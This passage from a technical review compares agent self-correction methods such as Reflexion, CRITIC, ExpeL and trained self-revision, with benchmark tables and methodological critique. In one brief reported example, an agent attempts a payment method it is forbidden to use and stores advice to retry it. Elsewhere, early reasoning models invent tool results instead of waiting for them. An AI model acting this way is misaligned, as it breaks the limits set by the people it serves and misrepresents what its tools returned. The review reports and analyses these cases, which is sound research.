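Unlike answers to questions, programs can often be tested before anyone knows the correct solution. Problem descriptions in HumanEval usually include a few example tests, separate from the hidden ones that determine the score. *AI Agents That Matter* used these example tests in three simple baselines. "Retry" asks GPT-4 for a program up to five times and stops when one passes. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5 over the five attempts. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The table gives averages over five runs on all 164 problems, with prices from April 2024.

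| Method | Problems solved (%) | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6 | $1.93 |
| Reflexion | 87.8 | $3.90 |
| Retry | 92.0 | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2 | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | $0.27 |
| LATS | 88.0 | $134.50 |

Both retry baselines beat Reflexion and cost over a third less. The worst of the five retry runs solved 91.4% of the problems, and the best Reflexion run solved 90.9%. With GPT-4 versions from June 2023, Reflexion scored 80.2% for $8.29, the model alone scored 86.5% for $2.94, and retry scored 88.8% for $3.95. LATS cost more than 50 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems, although it had beaten Reflexion in Zhou and colleagues' results.

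These numbers don't isolate the effect of reflection, because the methods used different tests. The retry baselines used the example tests from the problem description, which are correct. Reflexion used tests the model wrote, which sometimes reject a correct program, so it may have lost because of its tests rather than its reflections. *AI Agents That Matter* does not report a trial that gave both methods the same tests. It leaves open whether reflection helps with code, and suggests that harder programming tasks might give a different result.

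Zhou and colleagues come closer to such a trial with GPT-3.5, because their ReAct agent also received the results of model-written tests after each program. Reflexion scored 68.1% on HumanEval, compared with 56.9% for ReAct and 46.9% for chain of thought. On MBPP, the scores were 70.0%, 67.0% and 54.9%. ReAct, which didn't use reflections, achieved about half of Reflexion's gain over chain of thought on HumanEval and most of it on MBPP. Zhou and colleagues don't report what these runs cost, so Reflexion's remaining lead over ReAct could reflect extra attempts.

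### Critique with and without a tool

CRITIC has the model search the web or run code while it criticises a finished draft. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) compares this method with the same procedure without the tool, where the model has to supply the evidence from memory. That version is the closest to Self-Refine in the paper's tests. The table gives ChatGPT's exact-match scores on 500 questions from each dataset. AmbigNQ consists of questions that people typed into Google, with several accepted answers where a question is ambiguous.

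| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 52.6 | 75.4 | 35.8 |
| ReAct | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |
| Critique without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| Critique with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |

ReAct beat self-consistency by three points on HotPotQA but lost to it by almost twelve on TriviaQA. Trivia questions often need one fact that the model can produce without search, so an agent that relies on search results can replace a correct answer with one based on an unhelpful page. Drafting an answer before searching avoided most of that loss. Critique without search gained 3.4 points on AmbigNQ and less than one point on each of the other two datasets. With the older model text-davinci-003, it lowered the AmbigNQ score from 44.2% to 42.0%.

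Gou and colleagues did not give the methods equal budgets. Critique with search could take three rounds with several searches in each, while self-consistency used ten chains. They also tested critique with an answer key that identified the wrong answers, so that the model corrected only those. This version reached 44.3% on HotPotQA, compared with 42.0% for sampling new answers with the help of the key. Sampling scored higher on TriviaQA, at 82.0% to 80.9%. Critique had a clear lead only on AmbigNQ, at 69.6% to 60.9%.

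For mathematics, the model wrote a short program to calculate each answer, and the tool was a code interpreter. ChatGPT solved 72.5% of the GSM8K problems with its first program, 77.0% after a critique without the interpreter's output and 78.2% after one with it. The weaker model, text-davinci-003, fell from 70.1% to 68.3% after a critique without the output, but rose from 70.1% to 72.2% after one with it.

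Outside such benchmarks, even scoring is difficult. Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, had one 7-billion-parameter model list the datasets mentioned in up to 50 conference papers. A fixed sequence of prompts produced 158 records. A ReAct-style agent that retried when simple rules flagged a poor result produced 165, and one that also wrote reflections produced 168. Each system ran once, and without an answer key, nobody knows how many of the reflecting agent's ten extra records were correct.

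## Why do written reflections sometimes repeat or entrench a mistake?

A Reflexion agent's explanation of its failure is partly a guess, because a pass-or-fail result carries little information. If any one of 30 actions could have been the mistake, identifying it takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits, and the result supplies at most one. The explanation then goes into the next prompt without being marked as a guess.

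In an example from *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), an agent has to change a travel reservation but is not allowed to pay with a travel certificate. It tries to do so anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order, so it stores advice in its memory to reorder them and try the forbidden payment again.

The cause can also lie many moves before the failure. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes game-playing agents whose reflections dealt mainly with the final position, although much earlier decisions had lost the game. In one game, where the player has to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board, the agent expanded its strategy notes by about a tenth after a loss, then faced nearly the same emergency again. The notes contained the right ideas, but the agent had not turned them into a short rule it could apply in time.

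### False reflections in the Reflexion logs

Dixit and colleagues searched for false explanations in the logs that came with the original Reflexion code. In the main set of logs, GPT-3.5 played 134 ALFWorld games, with up to 15 attempts at each. The agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection in 50 of those games.

They counted a reflection as false if it did not mention the object that the task was about. They also measured how often the agent repeated itself:

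repetition rate = near-copies of earlier reflections ÷ (all reflections − 1)

A near-copy is a reflection whose text is at least 85% similar to an earlier one. Dixit and colleagues call a memory frozen if at least half of its reflections are near-copies, and they found frozen memories in 16 of the 50 games. Those games took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for games in which the reflections kept changing. None of the 121 reflections in the 16 games mentioned the right object. In one game, the agent had to put a cooled mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though it had read the correct task description at the start of every attempt.

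Frozen memories might only be a sign that the games were hard. To check, Dixit and colleagues replayed the 16 games with GPT-3.5, allowing ten attempts at each and wiping the memory before every attempt. On its first attempt, the agent solved two games that had taken seven and eight attempts with reflections. It never solved the other 14. The researchers conclude that false memories directly harmed the agent's play in two games, and that the other 14 were too hard for the model regardless.

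The second conclusion doesn't fit their own results table, which lists how many attempts each game took in the original logs. Two of the "too hard" games took only two and three attempts, so an agent with supposedly false memories solved games that an agent without memory failed ten times. Either the two set-ups differed, or some of these reflections were useful. A reflection can leave out the object and still give good advice, such as where to find the lamp. The score of zero out of 121 also depends on matching each log to the right game file, because the object was taken from the file name. The best evidence of harm comes from only two games, which the agent solved right away without memory.

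Dixit and colleagues tested two remedies on the same 16 games. In the first, the model had to quote the action that failed, give the cause and name specific objects in its new plan. The agent solved the same two games as it had with its memory wiped. In the second, a program listed every action that had produced "Nothing happens" and every repeated action, and the model wrote its reflection from that list. The repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and the agent solved three games. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, but the new prompt began with the task description and asked for exact object names, so the model only had to copy them.

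Without any remedy, GPT-4o mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but solved only two of the 16 games. A newer model may therefore state the task correctly and still fail to identify what went wrong.

Frozen memories were more common in WebShop (55 of 67 tasks) and less common in HumanEval (4 of 23). Dixit and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, since a failed unit test gives more detail than a wrong purchase. In more than half of the frozen WebShop reflections, the model wrote something like "I clicked the wrong item" without saying which requirement the item had missed. That fits the 2023 finding that Reflexion did not improve results on WebShop. But detailed feedback did not fix the four frozen HumanEval problems. When the model received the exact test that had failed, it solved one problem it had failed before and failed one it had solved.

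### Lessons drawn from bad luck

Sometimes an agent fails even though it did nothing wrong. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether eleven current models recognize this. Each of its 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting data, offered a choice of two tools. A log of several hundred past runs showed that one tool worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, but the tool failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then read the lesson, the log and the last result, and chose a tool for the next run.

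The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson in memory and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note in its place. In both cases, they had the same log and knew about the same failure. The lesson contained no new evidence about the tools, so an ideal reader would have ignored it.

The models varied widely around this average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases after reading its own lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one of its lessons, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that about one run in eight was bound to fail and that this failure didn't show the choice was wrong.

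Some switches to the worse tool were not clear errors. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the better tool could plausibly have just broken. It was only about 4 points in the other half, where the log included a note that failures were independent of each other.

Nakayashiki's instructions for writing lessons came from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system that uses a separate prompt to elicit recovery procedures after failures. Adding a note that one outcome doesn't prove a decision right or wrong reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one neutral prompt for successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needs to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Reflexion's ALFWorld prompt has no such option, since it requires a new plan after every failure.

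### Repeating the same kind of failure

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, looked at what happens when the model knows the rules and learns that it has broken one. They asked the model to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid new item needed a tempting wrong answer, one correct answer and clear wording, and it could not copy an existing item.

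The eight models were GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek's reasoning model, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each wrote four items in each of eight sessions. Three language models judged the items, and an item failed if any judge found a fault. Each of the eight models then explained its failures and wrote itself advice in three forms: keywords, an explanation and step-by-step instructions. It tried to write replacements for the failed items, once using each form of advice and once with no advice.

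The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%, averaged over the four kinds of retry. But 85.36% of the 567 replacements that failed did so in the same way as the original item. The published counts imply 788 replacements in total, so about 61% of all replacements repeated the original fault and 28% were valid.

Some repetition would occur by chance. If nine out of ten failures were copied items, for instance, two unrelated failures would usually both be copies. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated this baseline by shuffling the kinds of failure among the failed replacements for the same task and type of advice. The baseline was 74.69%, so the models repeated their faults about 11 percentage points more often than expected by chance. This excess is statistically clear but much smaller than the overall repetition rate.

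The success rate is stronger evidence that the models mostly benefited from another try. About 28% of replacements were valid, compared with 23% of first attempts. Retrying without advice worked about as well as retrying with keywords or instructions. Retrying with the written explanation worked somewhat better overall, but the advantage was not clear for six of the eight models.

In one session, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in number every day. It reasoned that the riddle was widely shared but not part of the test, when it was actually one of the test's original items. On the second attempt, the model submitted the same riddle with the same justification. It took the ban on copying into account but did not properly check its choice against the items it was supposed to avoid.

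These results depend on language-model judges, which agreed only moderately with human raters (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The study also covers only one unusual task.

### Several critics instead of one

Ozer and colleagues argue that a model diagnosing its own failure tends to justify its first idea. In their runs, reflections often restated the faulty reasoning or made only superficial changes, and programs kept the same indexing mistakes across attempts.

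In one HumanEval problem, a function named "double_the_difference" has to return the sum of the squares of the positive odd numbers in a list. After a failed attempt, the model wrote in its reflection that the function should double the difference between the elements, apparently because of the name. It then rewrote the whole program to do that.

Multi-Agent Reflexion (MAR) replaces the single reflection with a debate among critics with different instructions, such as a skeptic and a strict logician. Each critic diagnoses the failure, they discuss their diagnoses for up to two rounds, and a judge combines them into one reflection for the next attempt. Every role uses GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

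| Test | GPT-3.5 baseline | Reflexion | MAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 32.0 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| HumanEval | 67.1 | 76.4 | 82.6 |

MAR needed about three times as many model calls as Reflexion. It gained three questions out of 100 on HotPotQA and about ten problems on HumanEval. On HumanEval, though, MAR had up to three attempts at each problem, whereas Ozer and colleagues describe a limit of two for their Reflexion runs. They did not test whether Reflexion would do as well with the extra attempts and calls, so the benefit of the debate itself is uncertain.

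Adding more critics also can't correct a scoring error. On one HotPotQA question, exact-match scoring marked MAR's answer, "women's interest magazines", wrong five times because the reference answer was "fortnightly women interest magazine".

*Beyond Self-Reflection* proposes a stricter separation, in which a third party writes the lesson and reviewers must approve it unanimously before the system stores it.

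### Turning lessons into rules for other tasks

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, had an agent collect experience on a set of training tasks and use it on new ones:

1. The agent attempts the training tasks with Reflexion, and the system keeps both its failed and its successful trajectories.
2. GPT-4 compares a failure with a success at the same task, or looks for common features in several successes. It can add a rule to a list, edit one, or vote a rule up or down.
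3. A new rule starts with a score of 2. An upvote or an edit adds one and a downvote subtracts one, and the system deletes a rule that reaches 0.
4. On a new task, the agent gets the whole list of rules, along with successful trajectories from the most similar training tasks.

One rule from HotPotQA was to consider that the answer might already be in the observations. Agents with this rule were more likely to give their best answer at the end of an attempt instead of saying that the information was unavailable.

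The table gives success rates with GPT-3.5 as the acting model. Reflexion had three retries at each test task, while the other agents had one attempt.

| Method | HotPotQA (%) | ALFWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28 | 40 |
| Reflexion, after three retries | 40 | 54 |
| ExpeL, rules only | 36 | 50 |
| ExpeL, similar trajectories only | 31 | 55 |
| ExpeL, both | 39 | 59 |

ExpeL matched Reflexion on HotPotQA and beat it on ALFWorld without retrying any test task. It needs a record of which training attempts succeeded, but it doesn't need the correct answer to a user's new question. In ALFWorld, most of the gain came from showing the agent successful attempts at similar tasks, which fits the earlier finding that ReAct depends on examples of the same type of chore. Rules learned from HotPotQA, adapted with a few FEVER examples, raised the FEVER score from 63% to 70%.

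Zhao and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 the agent's reflections when it wrote the rules. The HotPotQA score fell from 39% to 29%, almost back to ReAct's 28%. They suspect that some reflections contained made-up claims that misled GPT-4. Comparing a failure directly with a success avoids this problem, because the successful trajectory shows what worked.

*Meta-Policy Reflexion* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) turns reflections into rules but adds a check on the agent's actions. The system puts the relevant rules into the prompt. If the agent then proposes an action that the environment or a fixed constraint doesn't allow, the system has it choose again or uses a safe default.

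Using Qwen3-32B, Wu and colleagues built up rules over five rounds on 60 ALFWorld games, then tested the agent once on 74 others. It completed 87.8% with the rules alone and 91.4% with the rules and the check. Reflexion completed 86.9% after six rounds on the test games themselves. The agent with the rules alone was ahead of Reflexion by less than one game, but it had only one attempt at each. They report no score for plain ReAct or for the check without the rules, so it is unclear how much the rules added. They also caution that the games have similar structures, which makes it easier for rules to carry over.

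### How a false rule spreads

A false reflection can spoil further attempts at one task, but a false rule in ExpeL goes into the prompt for every later task, because the agent receives the whole list of rules. Dixit and colleagues point out this danger but did not test it. Voting gives only limited protection. A new rule stays on the list unless downvotes outnumber upvotes and edits by two, and the same model writes the rules and votes on them. The check in Meta-Policy Reflexion doesn't test whether the rules are true either. If a rule wrongly said that mugs are never on desks, the check would still allow the agent to search the cupboards instead.

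A false rule can also keep the agent from finding the evidence against it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that wrongly concludes that a software function always returns errors with a certain setting. The agent stops using that setting, so it never finds out that the setting can work. In a system that runs for weeks, one such belief could affect thousands of decisions. The survey suggests requiring each lesson to cite specific failures, for example three separate errors before the agent may call a function unreliable. This would also help with chance failures like those in Nakayashiki's tests, where the lesson came from a single run.

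### ReAct and Reflexion on games and household tasks

*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) compared Reflexion with plain ReAct in environments that an agent plays repeatedly. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid with hidden holes, and the episode ends if it falls into one. In CrafterMini, it gathers materials and makes tools. The comparison also included three ALFWorld games.

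They tested another version of ReAct that stores short facts, such as the position of a hole, instead of general advice. The model proposes facts after each episode, and the system keeps a fact only if it helps the model predict what happened in that episode. The table shows the total reward over 300 steps, where higher is better.

| Environment | Random moves | ReAct | Reflexion | ReAct with stored facts |
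|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4 × 4 | −80.0 | −265.2 | −61.1 | 20.2 |
| CrafterMini | −289.0 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 149.7 |
| ALFWorld, game A | 0.0 | 12.6 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld, game B | 0.0 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| ALFWorld, game C | 0.0 | 12.5 | 11.3 | 10.6 |

Reflexion was far better than ReAct only on FrozenLake, where an agent without memory can keep falling into the same holes. Even there, it was just slightly better than moving at random, and it did worse than random on an 8 × 8 board. In CrafterMini, the two methods performed about equally, given the large variation between runs. Reflexion was slightly worse in all three ALFWorld games.

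The stored facts helped in three of the five environments. They helped most on FrozenLake, probably because a fall shows which square to avoid. A fact such as "There is a hole at column 3, row 0" is also easier to use than advice to move more carefully. But the facts lowered the score in two of the ALFWorld games, so short, specific memories don't always help.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* found almost no difference between ReAct and Reflexion when an agent had to control several devices at once. On 250 such tasks, their F1 scores, which penalize both missing and unnecessary commands, were within about one percentage point for all six models. Reflexion was slightly behind for five. Most models did better without either pattern. On 25 harder tests about recovering from failures, such as a power cut, Reflexion led by 4.8 points with gpt-oss-120b and trailed by 5.5 with DeepSeek-R1.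 The uncertainty was about plus or minus eight to ten points, so these differences may be noise.

That system reflects during an attempt instead of between attempts, so its results provide little evidence about learning from one attempt to the next. Its evaluator gives each step a score of 0 or 1, and the algorithm multiplies the scores. After a single 0, the product stays at 0, so the agent writes a new reflection after every remaining action.

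### When a stored lesson helps

A lesson is more likely to help if the cause of the failure is obvious, as when an agent falls into a hole in FrozenLake. The agent also has to know where the lesson applies. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, added free-form lessons to an agent's memory and tested them on other tasks. The lessons often helped with tasks of the same kind but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons did the most harm, including on tasks the agent could already solve. Some harmful lessons contained a valid rule that was stated too broadly, and narrowing the rule could keep its benefit.

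Their remedy is to treat each lesson as a hypothesis. The agent states when the lesson applies, and the system runs test tasks with and without it. It stores the lesson only if

G ≥ η, P ≤ δ and D ≤ β,

where G is the average gain on tasks the lesson should help with, P is the failure rate on cases chosen to expose overgeneralization, and D is the average loss on tasks the agent already solved. The designer sets the three limits. A lesson that helps but fails in a recognizable group of cases gets one chance to be narrowed. With this procedure, 3.6% of the stored lessons were harmful. The cost is many extra runs for each lesson, and it works only where a program or another outside check can score the results.

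An easier test is whether the agent succeeds after applying the lesson. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes agents that repair a mistake and keep the lesson from the repair. The experiment covered 185 earlier mistakes on three agent benchmarks. Each agent faced the same tasks three times, with up to two attempts each time. Agents with stored lessons solved 18.9% of the tasks all three times, compared with 9.7% for agents that only retried. Once repaired, a mistake stayed fixed through all three encounters in 67.3% of cases with lessons and 42.9% without.

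Both agents had the same number of attempts, so extra chances can't explain the difference. But the tasks were identical across attempts, so a lesson could help just by recording a solution that had worked. Success on a later attempt doesn't prove that the lesson's explanation was right, as the mug-and-desk-lamp game showed. Even a correct lesson helps only if the model acts on it, which is one reason to train models to recover from errors instead. On VitaBench, a test of long tool-use tasks, a model trained this way in *Agent-Reflex* (2026) scored 17.5%, compared with 6.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model using Reflexion.

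## Do models trained to reason still need these patterns?

ReAct, Self-Refine and Reflexion used models that went straight to an answer unless prompted otherwise. Reasoning models have learned to write a long chain of thought first, and they often correct mistakes in it. Some of the behaviour that once needed a prompt is therefore now the default.

According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for Claude developers, a model with thinking switched on restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops approaches that fail before it writes the answer. Without thinking, it can't check its work or change course before answering. This process is much like Self-Refine, except that the draft, criticism and revision are all in one response. Thinking can also appear between tool calls, as in ReAct. It is on by default from the Claude 5 models onwards, and developers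 can't turn it off on several of them, including Claude Opus 5.5.

Reflexion's memory is the part that training has not built into the model. A reasoning model starts a new attempt with the same weights and has no record of the last attempt unless software has stored one. In its guide to prompting Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suggests having the model review its past sessions, pick out the main lessons and save them for later use. This is close to Reflexion, except that the lessons don't have to come from failures.

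### How developers' advice has changed

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to its o3 and o4-mini generation of reasoning models, tells developers to avoid prompts such as "think step by step". These models already reason internally, so the instruction is unnecessary and can make results worse. The guide also recommends trying a prompt without examples first, whereas ReAct's original prompts consisted largely of examples.

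The change was gradual. OpenAI's later guide to GPT-5.1, quoted by The Decoder, still offered an instruction to plan before every tool call and reflect on the results, which is nearly a description of ReAct. By contrast, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that the model may test a small code change more broadly than necessary, and supplies a prompt that limits repeated checks. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* likewise lists over-verification among the differences between Claude Opus 5 and earlier Opus models, but it still includes a prompt to reflect carefully on tool results.

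Anthropic also used to promote a "think" tool, which let Claude write down its reasoning in the middle of a task, much like a ReAct thought. It now recommends the built-in feature in most cases. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its programming agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This result doesn't show how much instructions to reflect matter on their own, because a programming agent's instructions cover many other things.

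With ReAct, a developer can edit an agent's thoughts, as Yao and colleagues did to rescue a failed ALFWorld game. Built-in thinking removes this option. A developer using Claude, for example, sees at most a summary of the reasoning and must pass the encrypted original back unchanged.

### ReAct and Reflexion on reasoning models

Documentation gives a company's advice, not a controlled comparison. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, ran ReAct and Reflexion on three ordinary models and five reasoning models. Their framework, LaRMA, has nine tasks in three groups:

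- Tool usage: recognizing when a tool is needed, choosing the right one, and calling it with the right parameters.
- Plan design: writing a plan, working out what state the world is in after a plan has run, and replanning after an unexpected event.
- Problem solving: ALFWorld, WebShop and HotPotQA.

Most tasks had 55 problems, so one problem changes the success rate by 1.8 percentage points. Each cell below gives the success rate with ReAct, then with Reflexion. The first three models are the ordinary ones.

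| Model | Writing a plan | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0 → 50.9 | 83.6 → 90.9 | 70.9 → 87.3 | 27.3 → 32.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20.0 → 36.4 | 89.1 → 98.2 | 81.8 → 98.2 | 29.1 → 34.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0 → 80.0 | 94.5 → 96.4 | 70.9 → 83.6 | 30.9 → 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.6 → 100 | 83.6 → 96.4 | 78.2 → 98.2 | 43.6 → 54.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 90.9 → 96.4 | 89.1 → 100 | 76.4 → 87.3 | 30.9 → 38.2 |
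| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 61.0 → 90.2 | 78.2 → 94.5 | 76.4 → 94.5 | 30.9 → 38.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 19.4 → 35.5 | 5.5 → 7.3 | 14.5 → 21.8 | 0 → 0 |
| GLM-Zero | 0 → 18.2 | 29.1 → 58.2 | 27.3 → 54.5 | 10.0 → 20.0 |

With ReAct, the best reasoning models were far ahead at writing plans but had no clear lead in ALFWorld or WebShop. The two weakest models in the table are also reasoning models, so training a model to reason did not by itself make it a good agent.

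Zhou and colleagues conclude that Reflexion helped the reasoning models less, perhaps because a separate reflection step overlaps with reasoning the model already does. Their results show a smaller gain only for writing plans, where ordinary models gained an average of 22 points and reasoning models 15, though two of the reasoning models already scored above 90%. In ALFWorld the reasoning models gained more (14 points against 6), and on WebShop and HotPotQA the two groups gained about the same.

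But these gains don't show that the written reflections helped. Reflexion ran for up to five rounds, and Zhou and colleagues don't report results for retrying without reflections. On the task of recognizing whether a tool is needed, five of the eight models reached 100% with Reflexion, including QwQ-32B-Preview, which answered no HotPotQA questions correctly. Rejecting one answer to a yes-or-no question reveals that the other is correct, and extra chances probably explain much of the improvement on other tasks too.

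In another test, an ordinary model acted and a reasoning model wrote the reflections. When DeepSeek-R1 reflected on Llama 3.1 70B's failed plans, the success rate was 78.2%, compared with 50.9% when Llama wrote its own reflections. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.6% when it wrote the plans itself with plain ReAct. The stronger model was more useful doing the task than correcting a weaker one, as with ChatGPT and Vicuna in the Self-Refine paper.

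### Removing the thoughts from ReAct

If a reasoning model already thinks before it acts, it should perform almost as well when the prompt no longer asks for thoughts. Zhou and colleagues tested this with two ordinary models and two reasoning models on the three problem-solving tasks. Each cell gives the success rate with thoughts, then without them.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
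| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6 → 76.4 | 70.9 → 78.2 | 27.3 → 30.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 → 83.6 | 70.9 → 87.3 | 30.9 → 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6 → 80.0 | 78.2 → 70.9 | 43.6 → 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 89.1 → 94.5 | 76.4 → 89.1 | 30.9 → 43.6 |

The ALFWorld results fit the prediction. Without thoughts, the two ordinary models won four and six fewer of the 55 games and DeepSeek-R1 won two fewer, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three more. The WebShop and HotPotQA results do not fit, because both ordinary models did better without thoughts and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse, as it had on ALFWorld. Of the four models, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly did not benefit from ReAct's thoughts, and most of the other differences are small enough to be noise.

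The result for worked examples is clearer. When Zhou and colleagues removed them from the ALFWorld prompt, GPT-4o fell from 89.1% to 5.5% and Llama 3.1 70B from 83.6% to 10.9%. The reasoning models fell less, DeepSeek-R1 to 63.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 70.9%. Bhambri and colleagues' objection that ReAct depends on examples that match the task therefore applies less to these two models, although both still lost about 20 points.

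Long internal reasoning can't, however, replace the step in which ReAct stops and reads a tool's result. On a task that required calling tools with the right parameters, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 16.2%, against 89.2% for GPT-4o. They tended to plan several actions at once and invent the results instead of waiting for the tool, and Reflexion didn't raise either score. These were early reasoning models, and developers have since trained tool use into their successors.

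### How much of the built-in checking is useful?

A reasoning model's self-corrections use tokens too. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how many, then suppressed some of the self-corrections. They split each chain of thought into steps at the blank lines and counted a step as reflection if it contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". In an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, reflection took 23% of the reasoning tokens on GSM8K and 36% on MATH-500.

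Answers with more reflection were less often correct, but harder questions also prompt more reflection, so this says little about cause. To separate the two, Yan and colleagues changed the amount of reflection on the same questions. For each layer of the network, they averaged the internal activations at the first token of reflection steps (the set R) and of other steps (N), and took the difference:

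d = mean(z over R) − mean(z over N)

During generation, they replaced the activation z with z + λd at the start of each new step. A negative λ makes the model less likely to begin a reflection, and a positive λ makes it more likely. The table shows accuracy before and after the strongest suppression, and the reasoning tokens saved.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens saved | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens saved |
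|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.1 → 88.3 | 48.5% | 86.0 → 82.1 | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 95.2 → 95.1 | 43.2% | 91.4 → 89.2 | 32.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 96.5 → 96.4 | 32.4% | 93.1 → 92.7 | 20.9% |

The two larger models lost almost no accuracy on easy school problems, but the 14-billion-parameter model lost 2.2 points on the competition problems in MATH-500, so some of its reflection was useful. With a positive λ, which increases reflection, the same model used nearly three times as many tokens on GSM8K and its accuracy fell slightly.

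The intervention cut the 8-billion-parameter model's token use on GSM8K by 48.5%, although reflection made up only 23% of the tokens. It must therefore have removed other text as well, such as the fresh calculations that follow a "Wait".

Yan and colleagues also found that the model's next-word predictions were more uncertain just before it began to reflect (an average entropy of 0.73, compared with 0.60 before other steps). This suggests that the model checks its work partly in response to uncertainty. Self-Refine, by contrast, prompts the model to critique every draft, regardless of how uncertain its predictions are.

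### Prompting a model to correct itself, or training it to

The critiques in Self-Refine are weak because the model was never trained to recognise which of its revisions are improvements. Reinforcement learning can teach it this. SCoRe, a method by Kumar and colleagues, trains the model over several turns to revise its own answers and rewards the revisions that work. The model has to correct itself without being told whether its earlier answer was correct.

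*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PASR, a method that trains a model to revise while it is still writing. The model can insert a marked revision at any point in its reasoning. The reward has separate parts for correct format, answer quality and revision. The revision part is based on comparing the answer with the average of several answers that the same model wrote without revising. It is +1 if the revised answer is clearly better, −1 if it is clearly worse and −0.5 if there is little difference. The penalty for a pointless revision is meant to stop the model from changing answers that were already right.

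They compared the methods on ten tests of mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and summarization. The table gives the average scores of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 55.9 |
| Self-Refine | 57.5 |
| Self-Refine with an answer key | 62.3 |
| SCoRe | 48.2 |
| PASR's format, by prompt only | 40.2 |
| PASR's format, learned from examples | 57.0 |
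| PASR, with reinforcement learning | 61.7 |

The last three rows compare three ways of producing the same behaviour. Asking for revisions in a prompt lowered the score by almost 16 points, though the model may have lost some of those points by mishandling the required tags. Fine-tuning on examples produced a small gain. Reinforcement learning produced a larger gain, nearly as large as that of Self-Refine with an answer key.

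Self-Refine's average gain of 1.6 points is fragile, because more than half of it came from AIME 2024, where Self-Refine solved five of 30 problems instead of two. On four of the ten tests, its scores were identical to those of the single answer. Training a model to correct itself does not guarantee a gain either, since SCoRe did worse than no correction in this comparison. Han and colleagues ran SCoRe themselves, so the low score may reflect their set-up. With the newer Qwen3-8B, SCoRe raised the average from 60.9 to 64.0. Self-Refine reached 65.0 on that model, but its scores fell on all three mathematics tests and rose mainly on everyday knowledge, reading and summarization.

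In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast for agents. When models had to estimate how much of the task they had completed before each WebShop action, success fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one case, the agent rated its progress at 80% because it mistook an available color option for one it had already selected.

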